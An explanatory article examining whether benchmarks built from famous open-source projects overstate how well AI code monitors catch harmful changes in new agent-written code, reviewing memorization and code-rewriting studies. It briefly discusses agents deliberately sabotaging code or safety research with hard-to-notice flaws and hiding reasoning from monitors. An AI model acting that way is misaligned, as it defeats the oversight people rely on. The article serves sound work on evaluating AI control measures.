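# Why tests of AI code monitors on well-known open-source code may overstate how well they oversee new AI-written code

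## What does a code monitor do, and what does a test of one show?

An AI code monitor is a language model that reads code written by another AI model and scores how suspicious it is. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by editing files and running commands) now write much of the internal software at AI companies, and the companies use monitors to check whether an agent has put something harmful into it. To measure how well a monitor detects harmful code, researchers need code whose flaws they already know. The most convenient source is open-source software, which anyone can read online. The monitor's training data probably included much of that code and years of public discussion of its bugs, but the code it reviews at work is mostly new. Tests on well-known projects may therefore make a monitor look better than it will be in use.

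### Why a laboratory has one model check another

At Google and Anthropic, AI now writes most of the new code, though people still direct the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that humans remain involved as parts of AI research are automated. But an engineer can be involved in a change without reading every line.

The volume of AI-written code has grown quickly. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024 and 50% by fall 2025, and the share has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Human developers then review this code. Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code going into production and that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The Next Web's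 *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint at Anthropic.

Ordinary code review looks for honest mistakes, but AI laboratories also worry that an agent might do damage on purpose. Google DeepMind's plan for its internal agents treats them "less like software tools and more like potential insider threats", in the words of Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). One of the threats in that plan is "work sabotage", and Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026) gives the example of agents quietly degrading safety research. In code, sabotage means a flaw or harmful change that the writer deliberately introduced.

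This is a precaution more than a description of what agents usually do. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, compare Google DeepMind's approach to that of a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but keeps a foot near the brake. Their team ran a prototype monitor over a million coding tasks, and most of the events it flagged came from agents that had misread an instruction or were too eager to finish the job.

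The *untrusted model* is a capable model whose code is reviewed because it might cause harm on purpose. The reviewer is ideally a *trusted monitor*, a model that its operators are confident is not working against them. The monitor is usually the weaker of the two, since the intentions of the most capable models are the hardest to vouch for. Anthropic's practice is somewhat similar. In August 2026 it was using Claude Opus 4.6 to check the output of internal agents after the fact, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a researcher's commentary on the company's document. Opus 4.6 was no longer new by then; Anthropic had published a sabotage risk report on it in February.

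An older model used as a monitor may fail to understand code written by a stronger model. It also has an earlier knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, so more of the code it reviews is code it cannot have seen in training.

### One review, from start to finish

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up part of a data-processing program. The agent edits three files and submits the edits as a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it joins the main code. The monitor receives the changed lines, perhaps with some of the surrounding code and a description of the task.

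A monitor may also receive the agent's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's monitors read this reasoning today, but Shah and Flynn expect it to become less reliable as models learn to keep their reasoning out of the visible text. Monitors would then have to rely more on what the agent did, which in a coding task is largely the code itself, so they would need to be good at judging code.

The monitor gives each code change a suspicion score, such as 72 out of 100. The scores have no fixed meaning, so another monitor might give the same change a 40. The operators choose a threshold, and every change that scores at or above it is flagged. A person reads the flagged changes and decides whether to reject them, ask for an explanation or let them through, while the rest get no extra review.

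This review can happen before or after the change takes effect. Shah and Flynn consider a delayed review good enough for low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, but they want the monitor to block the most dangerous actions before they take effect. Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 lists offline monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and separate monitoring of pull requests.

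In practice, reviewers' time limits how low the threshold can be set. According to SavvyMonk, a newsletter that summarised one of Anthropic's risk reports, a single monitor on code edits and commands produced roughly 10,000 positives a week. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 500 hours, or a working week for about twelve people. Raising the threshold reduces the number of positives, but the monitor then misses some real flaws.

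### Detection rate, precision and false alarms

Three measures describe how well a code monitor works. Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 code changes, of which 100 contain a real flaw and 900 are sound. It flags 150 changes, of which 60 are flawed and 90 are sound.

- The **detection rate** is the share of real flaws that the monitor finds: 60 out of 100, or 60%. Technical papers call this recall.
- **Precision** is the share of its warnings that point to a real flaw: 60 out of 150, or 40%.
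- The **false-positive rate** is the share of sound changes that it flags anyway: 90 out of 900, or 10%.

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the code the monitor checks. The table shows both effects with invented numbers.

| Case (1,000 changes each) | Flawed changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Detection rate | Precision | False-positive rate |
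|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flawed, original threshold | 60 | 90 | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| 100 flawed, lower threshold | 80 | 270 | 80% | 23% | 30% |
| 10 flawed, original threshold | 6 | 99 | 60% | 6% | 10% |

The last row matters most for interpreting published tests. The monitor is as good as in the first row, but flaws are ten times rarer, so about sixteen of every seventeen warnings are false alarms. Test sets often contain a much larger share of flawed code than a working company would produce, so a precision figure from a test can mislead even if memory doesn't affect the result. Coverage, the fraction of the agents' work that the monitor reads, also matters. A monitor with a 60% detection rate that reads a randomly chosen half of the changes will catch about 30% of the flaws.

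A company can estimate a monitor's precision from daily operations, because people check the flagged changes and learn which warnings were right. It cannot estimate the detection rate this way, because nobody examines the unflagged changes to count the flaws the monitor missed. The detection rate for deliberate sabotage is even harder to estimate, since there may be very few real cases. Measuring detection rates therefore requires tests on code whose flaws are already known.

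Popular open-source projects have a public record of their bugs. Users report bugs in public, maintainers discuss them, and the project's history contains both the faulty code and the corrected version. Security flaws that an attacker could use often also have a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Researchers can use this public record to check a monitor's answers, but it is probably also in the monitor's training data.

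### SWE-bench Verified, a test of repair

Much of the evidence on familiarity comes from one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 public Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the issue was fixed, and has to write a patch, a set of edits that fixes the issue. A program then applies the patch and runs the tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. A score of 70% means that the model's patches met both conditions on 350 of the 500 issues. Each issue also has a reference fix, a human-written change that the benchmark treats as the correct answer and that the model does not see.

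SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair code, whereas a monitor's job is to review it. In a repair task, the model gets an issue report describing the symptoms, and Brand and Denain note that reporters quite often suggest a solution as well. A monitor gets no such report. It reads a change that is probably fine and has to decide whether to raise an alarm, so it must be able to leave sound code alone as well as catch problems. Every SWE-bench Verified task has something to fix, so the benchmark can't measure a false-positive rate, and its repair scores can't be converted into detection rates. If familiarity with the code turns out to raise repair scores, that is a reason to suspect it also raises review scores, but this would need to be tested separately.

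### From a test score to a forecast

People who quote a monitor's test score usually want to know how well it will work on future code. If a monitor found 80% of the flaws in a set of famous projects, they would naturally expect it to find about 80% of the flaws in next month's code. That expectation assumes that the two kinds of code are alike in every way that affects the score. They can differ in at least four of these ways: how familiar the code is to the monitor, how difficult the flaws are, who wrote the code, and whether the flaws were deliberate.

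Tests on well-known code may overstate a monitor's ability because the code is *familiar*, meaning that it was probably in the model's training data, along with public discussion of it. Brand and Denain consider it safe to assume that current models have trained on the projects in SWE-bench Verified, on their later changes and even on the issues. Nearly half of the issues come from a single project, the web framework Django, and five projects supply more than 80%. A monitor could recall a particular flaw that people had written about, or recall how the correct version of a function normally reads and so detect an altered line. Neither kind of recall helps with a file that an agent has just written. Familiarity is still a matter of degree, because the new file may call public libraries that were in the training data. How much models remember of well-known projects is a question for experiments.

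Familiarity could also distort the threshold. If a monitor gives sound code low suspicion scores because it recognises the code, operators who set their threshold on well-known projects will get more false alarms on new code than they planned for.

*Difficulty* varies widely between sets of flaws. Human annotators judged that an experienced engineer could fix 39% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. Fixes in the under-15-minute group changed only five lines on average. The benchmark's issues were chosen for their clear descriptions and definite solutions, so they are tidier than those in daily work. Difficulty is also hard to estimate. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix four issues from the under-15-minute group, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. This is a small sample, but it suggests that two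 sets of flaws matched by estimated difficulty may still differ in actual difficulty.

The *authorship* of code has changed. Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, before AI agents wrote software, whereas a monitor inside an AI lab will mostly read code written by other models. It is unclear whether this makes monitoring easier or harder. AI-written code may have patterns that a related model can read easily, or mistakes that such a model tends to overlook.

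Then there is *intent*. Flaws in the public record are mostly accidents, whereas a saboteur can choose a flaw for being hard to notice.

A raw gap between two scores mixes the effects of all four differences. Suppose a monitor finds 80% of the flaws in famous projects and 50% of those in a company's private code. Familiarity might account for all 30 points, or for none of them if the private flaws were simply harder to find. The differences can also offset one another. If the flaws in the new code were easier, that could make up for the loss of familiarity and leave the two scores equal. Brand and Denain mention an ambiguous result on SWE-bench Multimodal, a related benchmark, where a model did better on issues from after its knowledge cutoff, the opposite of what we would expect from memory alone. The newer issues may have been easier, but there were too few of them to tell.

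A model's score can also depend on its scaffold, the software that lets it search files, edit them and run commands. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold raised GPT-4o's score from 23% to 33.2%. The difference was larger for DeepSeek R1-0528. Brand and Denain measured 33% with their own tools, while the developer reported 57.6% with different ones. So a 20-point gap between two research groups' scores may have nothing to do with the code.

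To isolate the effect of familiarity, a researcher has to keep the monitor, its tools and its threshold the same and compare flaws that match in difficulty, authorship and intent. The closest match is the same flaw, shown once in code the monitor's model has probably seen and once in a version it has not.

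## Do models remember well-known repositories?

Models remember well-known repositories to some extent. Leading models can write out pieces of famous open-source projects, and sometimes the fixes for old bugs, without being given the files. Researchers have shown this most clearly for the twelve Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. It is harder to tell how much of a project a model remembers, and harder still to tell how much that memory raises its scores.

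Three kinds of memory could help a monitor review familiar code, such as the Django function that checks a user's name and password. *Memory of the flaw* means the model has learned from bug reports, CVE records or later versions that this function once had a certain bug, and perhaps how the maintainers fixed it. *Memory of the code* means the model knows how the function normally reads, so an altered line looks out of place. *Memory of the layout* means the model knows the project's files, names and structure, such as which file handles logins.

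Memory of the flaw would distort tests that use historical bugs. Memory of the code matters most when testers plant new flaws in working code, because the monitor may remember the original code. Memory of the layout probably helps least, because the monitor already sees the changed lines, though it could still help the monitor guess how the rest of the project uses them.

### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

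In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed fixing. The models could not see the code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file the human developers had changed. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 was right 76% of the time and the other nine models 60% to 73%.

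A model could find the right path by remembering the bug, knowing the project's layout, or guessing from the issue. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on other sets of tasks. The table gives the results for two of the models. Its last column is from a separate experiment on reproducing code.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | o3: correct file | Claude 4 Opus: correct file | Claude 4 Opus: overlap with human code |
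|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 73% | 34.9% |
| Other tasks from the full SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 71% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 56% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 56% | 13.9% |

The paper's abstract gives 53% as the top score on projects outside the benchmark, slightly below the figures in its chart. Either way, o3 scored more than 20 points lower on these projects than on those in the benchmark. The seven outside projects include pandas, NumPy and PyTorch, so the models had probably seen plenty of their code too.

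Liang and colleagues infer that models have memorized individual benchmark tasks and are also biased towards the twelve projects as a whole. Their results support the first inference better. On newer issues from the twelve projects, four of the ten models did worse than on the outside projects, four did better and two did the same. Special knowledge of the twelve projects' layout should have helped with new issues too, so the advantage seems limited to the older issues. Still, a model that names the right file about half the time without seeing any files has probably learned the layout of many popular projects, inside and outside the benchmark.

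The gap may have causes other than memory. Some issues include a file path or an import statement that reveals the answer. When the researchers left out such issues, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the outside projects, so these hints explain little of the gap. Difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. The clear issue descriptions in SWE-bench Verified make the file easier to guess, which might account for some of o3's drop from 76% to 69% on the rest of SWE-bench. Projects also differ in size, and a project with more files has more wrong answers to choose from. The paper compares file counts and issue lengths for SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, but not for the seven outside projects.

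Another experiment found a much larger gap, partly because it required models to name every file that a fix had changed. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the text of each issue. The two models named every changed file for 65% and 63% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, against 8% to 19% in three sets of issues from other popular Python projects. But naming every file is harder when a fix changes more of them, whatever the model remembers. When one correct file was enough, the scores were 71% to 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 30% to 45% on the other three sets.

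The gap narrowed again when the models received a list of the project's files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored 84% on SWE-bench Verified and 87% on issues from January 2025, when naming one correct file was enough. A file list seems to partly replace memory of the project's layout. A monitor that can browse the project would have the same help on new code.

### Reproducing the code itself

For their second experiment, Liang and colleagues took the files that each fix had changed and deleted the functions involved. The model received the rest of the file, the issue and the names of the missing functions, and had to write the functions. The researchers then looked for runs of five consecutive tokens, the words, symbols and word fragments that a model reads and writes, that also occurred in the human version:

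$$\text{5-gram overlap} = \frac{\text{generated 5-grams that match the human code}}{\text{all generated 5-grams}} \times 100$$

Two programmers who solve the same problem will share some phrases, so an overlap of 34.9% would prove little by itself. A more informative result in the table is that Claude 4 Opus's overlap was nearly twice as high on SWE-bench Verified as on newer issues from the same projects. Models also differed greatly, with o3-mini reaching only 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

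A bug fix leaves most of a function unchanged, so this overlap mainly measures memory of the code. To look for memory of the fix, the researchers compared each model's output with both the faulty and the corrected function. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' output was a few percentage points closer to the corrected version. On the newer issues, the output of six of the eight models in this experiment was closer to the faulty version, which is what we'd expect if they had trained on the project before the fix. This kind of memory could make a monitor less likely to notice the bug, because the code it learned as normal contains it.

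A third experiment gave the models the lines just before each change and asked them to continue the code. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of the issues, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Some blocks may be short enough for a good programmer to guess, but the researchers ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no baseline for how often that happens. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) used a different method and found that every model it covered recalled concrete patch or test details for more than 18% of the issues.

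### What OpenAI got three models to reproduce

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. One of its two reasons was contamination, which means that a model's training data includes test material or its answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to search for remembered material in three others.

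For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns and could adapt its approach to their answers. It had the task's identifier, issue, reference fix and tests. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task had appeared. Because GPT-5 might have given away the solution, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaked hints, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

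All three models reproduced something specific:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a Django task. It wrote out details of the issue, which concerned usernames that end in a line break, and a fix with the correct new pattern and line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of another Django issue. It named the right file and function and produced the two lines that the reference fix adds. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function, where they would reject some valid logins.
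- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a four-line condition from the astronomy library Astropy, together with the comment above it, word for word. The fix had deleted those lines, so this is memory of the code as it stood before the fix.

OpenAI published examples but did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. Its method also shows what a model reveals under persistent questioning, which may be more than the model would use on its own. But a monitor sees the actual code, which is a much stronger cue than a task identifier.

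A different Django task gives better evidence that memory can change a score. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task anyway, and wrote in its reasoning that the parameter may have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. It was added in 4.1, and the model had apparently learned about it from Django's release notes. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

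OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. These roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was a test that required an unstated detail and so rejected correct solutions. Because OpenAI selected the 138 tasks for being hard to solve, the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the remaining tasks. It also doesn't measure contamination.

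Faulty tests lower a model's score, whereas contamination raises it. The two interact in cases such as `edit_only`, where even a model that reasons well fails unless it remembers the unstated detail. Something similar could happen in a test of code review if a function's flaw is known only from its CVE record and isn't visible in the code that the monitor receives. A model that remembers the record would then have an advantage that other models couldn't gain by reading the code carefully.

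### Measuring memory from a model's probabilities

With openly released models, researchers can do more than read the answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher can feed it an existing file and check how well it predicts each token. The usual summary is the average *negative log-likelihood* (NLL). For a file of N tokens it is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

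where the expression after "log" is the probability that the model gave to the actual token after reading everything before it. A low value means that the file held few surprises. An NLL of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% per token, and an NLL of 0.85 to about 43%.

*N-gram accuracy* is stricter. The researcher picks several starting points in the file, shows the model the text up to each one, and checks whether it continues with exactly the right tokens. For runs of five tokens:

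$$\text{5-gram accuracy} = \frac{\text{starting points where all five tokens match}}{\text{starting points tested}}$$

*Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) applied both measures to nine open models, using five collections of known bugs and, for comparison, 500 files from projects published in 2024. The 2022 model CodeGen-Multi showed the clearest signs of memory, on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs public since 2014. Its NLL was 0.15 on Defects4J and 0.85 on the new Java files, and its 5-gram accuracy was 82% on Defects4J and 48% on the new files. In one case it wrote out the rest of a corrected function, including the comments.

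The contrast was smaller for newer models. Llama 3.1 70B had a 5-gram accuracy of 51% on Defects4J and 41% on new Java files. Ramos and colleagues suggest that models memorize less when they train on far more data. Later results on Claude make it doubtful that this trend continued. In the completion experiment by Liang and colleagues, the share of issues with an exact match rose from 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for Claude 4 Opus.

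Neither measure can separate memory from ordinary predictability. The nine models got between 38% and 54% of the five-token runs in the new files exactly right, because so much code follows common patterns. New projects may also be less conventional than old ones, which would raise their NLL even if the models had memorized nothing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives the same warning about contamination tests in general. A corrected file also usually differs from the faulty one by only a few lines, so a low NLL on the corrected file is evidence that a model remembers the code, but little evidence that it remembers the flaw.

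Exact matching can also miss memorized code. Llama 3.1 70B lost credit on one file because it added a line break that wasn't in the original. For most commercial models, outsiders can't calculate the NLL of a file, so studies of those models rely on prompts and answers.

### Evidence that memory matters less than it seems

Some well-known datasets show surprisingly little sign of memory. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open code models on 19 datasets. They reasoned that a model that depends on having memorized a piece of code should do much worse after a small change to its wording, while a model that understands the code should hardly notice. For tasks with code as input, they replaced more and more variable names with random ones, in five steps, and recorded the largest drop in performance between one step and the next:

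$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_k\,(P_k - P_{k+1})$$

Here P is the model's average performance at each step. If P went from 0.80 to 0.78, then to 0.45 and 0.44, the sensitivity would be 0.33. Djiré and colleagues use this to estimate "memorization advantage", the extra performance a model gets from having seen the material before.

CVEFixes, a collection of real security flaws and their fixes, scored below 0.1 for every model. Defects4J scored 0.2 to 0.4, lower than the 0.5 to 0.8 of the other repair datasets. Both collections are old, public and widely suspected of contamination, so these results are evidence against the assumption that familiar test material always inflates scores. The study is also unusual in covering vulnerability detection, which is much closer to a monitor's work than repair is.

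However, the CVEFixes result has at least three possible explanations. The models may have learned general patterns of insecure code. Or they may have seen these examples so often that they recognise them under other names, as the researchers themselves suggest. This would explain why their figure for Defects4J is low even though Ramos and colleagues found strong signs of memory. Finally, the models may have been poor at the task to begin with. A model that guesses will do just as well after the renaming, so its sensitivity will be close to zero. Such poor performance is plausible, because in *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), a study of 834 samples from the Linux kernel, the best detection score was 52.1%, about two points above chance.

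The other five vulnerability datasets had sensitivities of 0.4 to 0.8. These values don't prove that the models remember the code either. Djiré and colleagues point out that a high value can also occur when a model relies on helpful variable names because it doesn't fully understand the code. The models they tested have between 7 and 33 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

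For more recent models there is a check by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark that draws on 18 open-source projects. They compared agents' successful solutions with the reference solutions in the projects' public history. Their main measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of added lines that the two solutions share divided by the number of different lines in both together:

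$$J = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A \cup R|}$$

A is the set of lines that the agent added, and R is the corresponding set for the reference solution. An agent that copied the reference would score close to 1. On refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35. On tasks that asked for new tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged between 0.08 and 0.11.

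The figures for new tests are strong evidence against copying, but those for refactoring are harder to interpret. If two solutions are equally long, a similarity of 0.51 means they share about two-thirds of their lines. But refactoring often moves existing code to a new place, so correct solutions will share many lines even without copying. A few solutions could also be copies without changing the average much, although Raghavendra and colleagues report that the overall distribution doesn't fit verbatim memorization. They add that this doesn't rule out contamination.

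They picked projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms, because they expected AI companies to avoid training on such code. Finding no copied solutions in those projects is therefore weak evidence about Django. The check also detects only copies of the solution, so it would miss an agent that remembered how the original code worked and wrote its own version.

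### Exposure, verbatim memory and a higher score

Suppose a test uses a ten-year-old bug from a famous project. *Exposure* means the bug or its fix was in the model's training data. *Verbatim memory* means the model can write out some of that text. A *higher score* means the model does better on the test than it would have without the exposure. Only a higher score makes the test misleading, and a model can have both exposure and verbatim memory without scoring higher.

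Models often remember little of the code they saw in training. Ramos and colleagues found 80% of the Defects4J projects in The Stack, a public collection of code that developers use to train models, but they note that a model doesn't necessarily memorize a sample it has seen once among billions. Contamination counts may also overstate how much of the relevant code a model saw. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, 84% of the samples counted as contaminated carried no usable memory signal, because the vulnerable functions were missing or mismatched across the datasets.

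*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added the answers to questions from seven benchmarks to a model's training data. The effect on the model's score grew with the number of repetitions and faded as training went on, but it was still measurable for answers that had appeared 144 times. Popular projects are copied widely across the internet, so their code is more likely than most to have a lasting effect.

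A model can also remember text without gaining anything from it. The username fix that Gemini 3 Flash recited changes a very short pattern in two places, and a capable model could probably have worked it out from the issue. In the `edit_only` case, by contrast, a vague memory of one parameter was enough to turn a likely failure into a pass, and a search for copied lines might have found nothing suspicious in the solution. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier experiments that distinguish between memorizing test examples and exploiting them to score better. Models exploited the examples more when they were larger and when the examples were repeated more often.

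*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* estimates the effect of leaked examples on a score by marking them all wrong and recalculating. This gives a pessimistic figure, because the model would have solved some of them anyway. *LeakScale* (2026) measures the effect more directly, by controlling the exposure and recording how the score changes. Outside testers can't control what a commercial monitor was exposed to in its original training.

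Some evidence suggests that models don't reliably use what they remember about known vulnerabilities. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) asked models about 500 CVE records but supplied the details of a different record each time. The models often accepted the wrong details and reasoned from them. They may have remembered the right details but followed the prompt instead, so the experiment doesn't show that they lacked the memory. It suggests that a misleading description attached to a code change could override what a monitor remembers.

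*Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands. A differentiated replication study on LLMs* (2025) proposes testing for memory by giving a model the wrong location for a known vulnerability. A model that works from the prompt should look there and fail to repair the flaw, while a model that reproduces a remembered fix would ignore the location and produce the correct patch.

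## What happens when familiar code is rewritten without changing what it does?

Models usually do worse on well-known code after researchers change how it looks without changing what it does. On SWE-bench Verified, one such change lowered four models' scores by between 6 and 14 percentage points. Familiarity probably explains part of that drop. But rewriting can also make code harder to understand, and only a few experiments try to separate the two effects.

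*Behaviour-preserving rewriting* changes how code looks, for example its names or the order of its functions, without changing what the program does. It comes closer than other designs to isolating the effect of familiarity, because the rewritten project still has the same bug and fixes are checked with the same tests, but whatever a model remembers of the original text should help it less.

A lower score after rewriting doesn't prove that memory was at work, though. Suppose a model fixes 60 of 100 famous bugs in their original form and 50 after a rewrite. It may have remembered the ten bugs it lost, or the new names may have confused it. To find out, researchers can also rewrite code that the model has never seen. If that costs ten bugs too, confusion explains the whole loss. If it costs nothing, familiarity is the likelier explanation. In general:

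$$\text{familiarity effect} \approx (S_{\text{old}} - S'_{\text{old}}) - (S_{\text{new}} - S'_{\text{new}})$$

Here S is the score on the original code and S′ is the score after rewriting, for old (familiar) and new (unfamiliar) tasks. The formula assumes that a rewrite confuses the model equally on both sets of tasks.

### Checking what the models remembered

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* applied this design to SWE-bench Verified, after a preliminary test of what the models had memorized. Human experts divided each issue into small pieces, ordered from broad to specific, and revealed them to the model round by round. The first prompt contained the task's identifier and a few of these pieces. No prompt included the project's files, the reference fix or the tests. After each round, the experts looked for correct details in the model's answer that had not yet appeared in the prompt.

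The researchers sorted the signs of memory by how specific they were. A model might name an affected file or function, describe the logic of the fix, or reproduce lines of the patch or details of the tests. Every model showed clear evidence of memory on more than 65% of the tasks.

The recall of patch or test details, on more than 18% of the tasks, is stronger evidence than the 65%, which probably includes answers that only named the right file or function. A good programmer can sometimes guess those from the issue, and running the same test on recent issues would have shown how often. OpenAI's audit had similar aims but used a model to ask the questions, so the two investigations support each other using different methods.

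### Four changes to the same project

The researchers then changed the appearance of each task at four levels:

- **Level 1** rewords the issue. One model writes the new version, and another checks that it keeps every requirement.
- **Level 2** renames the project's own files, modules, classes and functions. Django's class `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" then becomes "Ledger" in other names too. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries stay the same.
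- **Level 3** changes the order of functions and classes within a file, wherever the order makes no difference to the program.
- **Level 4** rewrites the code around the bug in a different form and leaves the bug in place.

Level 2 leaves the files unchanged. A translator between the agent and the project changes the names in everything the agent reads, including the issue, so the issue and the code still match. It converts the agent's commands back before they run.

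For levels 3 and 4, the researchers ran the project's tests on each rewritten version and kept it only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also inspected 100 randomly chosen tasks at each level. Tests can miss small changes in behaviour, but these checks make it unlikely that the rewriting broke many tasks.

Each agent worked on three differently rewritten versions of every task, and the scores after rewriting are averages over the three.

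| Model | Solved, original | Solved, new names only | Solved, all four levels | Average actions, original and all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 and 20 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 and 33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 and 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 51 and 92 |

Gemini's figures aren't comparable with the others because the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of memory. Its 14.4-point fall is the largest of the four, as we'd expect if memory matters. Running it on the other 200 tasks would have made this result much more informative, since the fall there should have been smaller.

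Renaming alone caused 57% of GPT-5.4-mini's total drop in score, 88% of GPT 5.1's and all of DeepSeek's. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points. Levels 3 and 4 each lowered scores by about 1 to 3 points.

However, renaming covered the whole project, whereas levels 3 and 4 changed only the files or pieces of code involved in the reference fix, because rewriting everything would have been too expensive. The results therefore don't show that names matter more than order or style in general, since reordering the whole project might have reduced performance more.

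### A Django bug under two sets of names

All four agents also had to do more work on the rewritten code. When all four changes were applied, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions and read about three and a half times as much text. Exploration made up 81.6% of its extra actions and 83.6% of DeepSeek's. To explore, the agents moved around the project, searched, read files and ran small experiments to see how the code behaved. Only a small part of the extra work was editing and testing.

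One Django task shows how this happens. Django automatically gives some classes methods with names like `get_FOO_display()`, where FOO is the name of a field. The bug was that Django overwrote a programmer's own version of such a method. With the original names, the agent listed the project's files, searched for the method's name in `django/db/models` and found two relevant files. One contained the line where Django installs its own method without checking whether the programmer has written one. The agent added the check and finished after 37 actions.

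In the rewritten project, the folder was called `storage_engine/object_models`, and the methods had names like `render_FOO_label()`. The agent listed all the Python files and searched the source code and the tests. Even after finding the right lines, it read the surrounding code and the configuration files and set up a small reproduction of the bug. It took 217 actions and submitted the same patch.

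The agent could evidently write this fix without the familiar names, but it took longer to find the right place in the code. The experiment allowed at most 250 actions per task, so a slightly longer search would have turned this success into a failure. On some of the tasks it no longer solved, the agent may have been able to fix the bug but spent too long looking for it.

If these agents did worse on unfamiliar code mostly because they searched more slowly, a monitor's performance should drop less than theirs did, because the monitor is given the changed lines at the start.

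The researchers also tried a task with no bug to fix, asking GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek 144 questions about three other open-source projects. With all four changes applied, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, while DeepSeek's barely changed, from 73.0 to 72.4. DeepSeek took 43% more actions and GPT-5.4-mini 18% more. Searching more seems to make up for much of the difficulty caused by unfamiliar names. A monitor that reads each code change once, with little chance to search the rest of the code, couldn't compensate this way.

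### Were the rewritten tasks simply harder?

`LedgerSuite` is a worse name than `QuerySet` for a set of database queries, even to a programmer who has never heard of Django, so the rewriting itself could make tasks harder. To test this, the researchers applied all four levels of rewriting to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. All 110 dated from after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them both before and after rewriting. By the formula above, the familiarity effect is 11.2 − 0 = 11.2 points.

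This is the right control, but it is small. The score of 17.27% means 19 solved tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved 24% fewer tasks after the code was rewritten. A drop of that size here would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. If we treat the two results as independent, the margin of error on their difference is about ten percentage points in either direction, or 11 tasks. The researchers also ran this control on only one of their four models.

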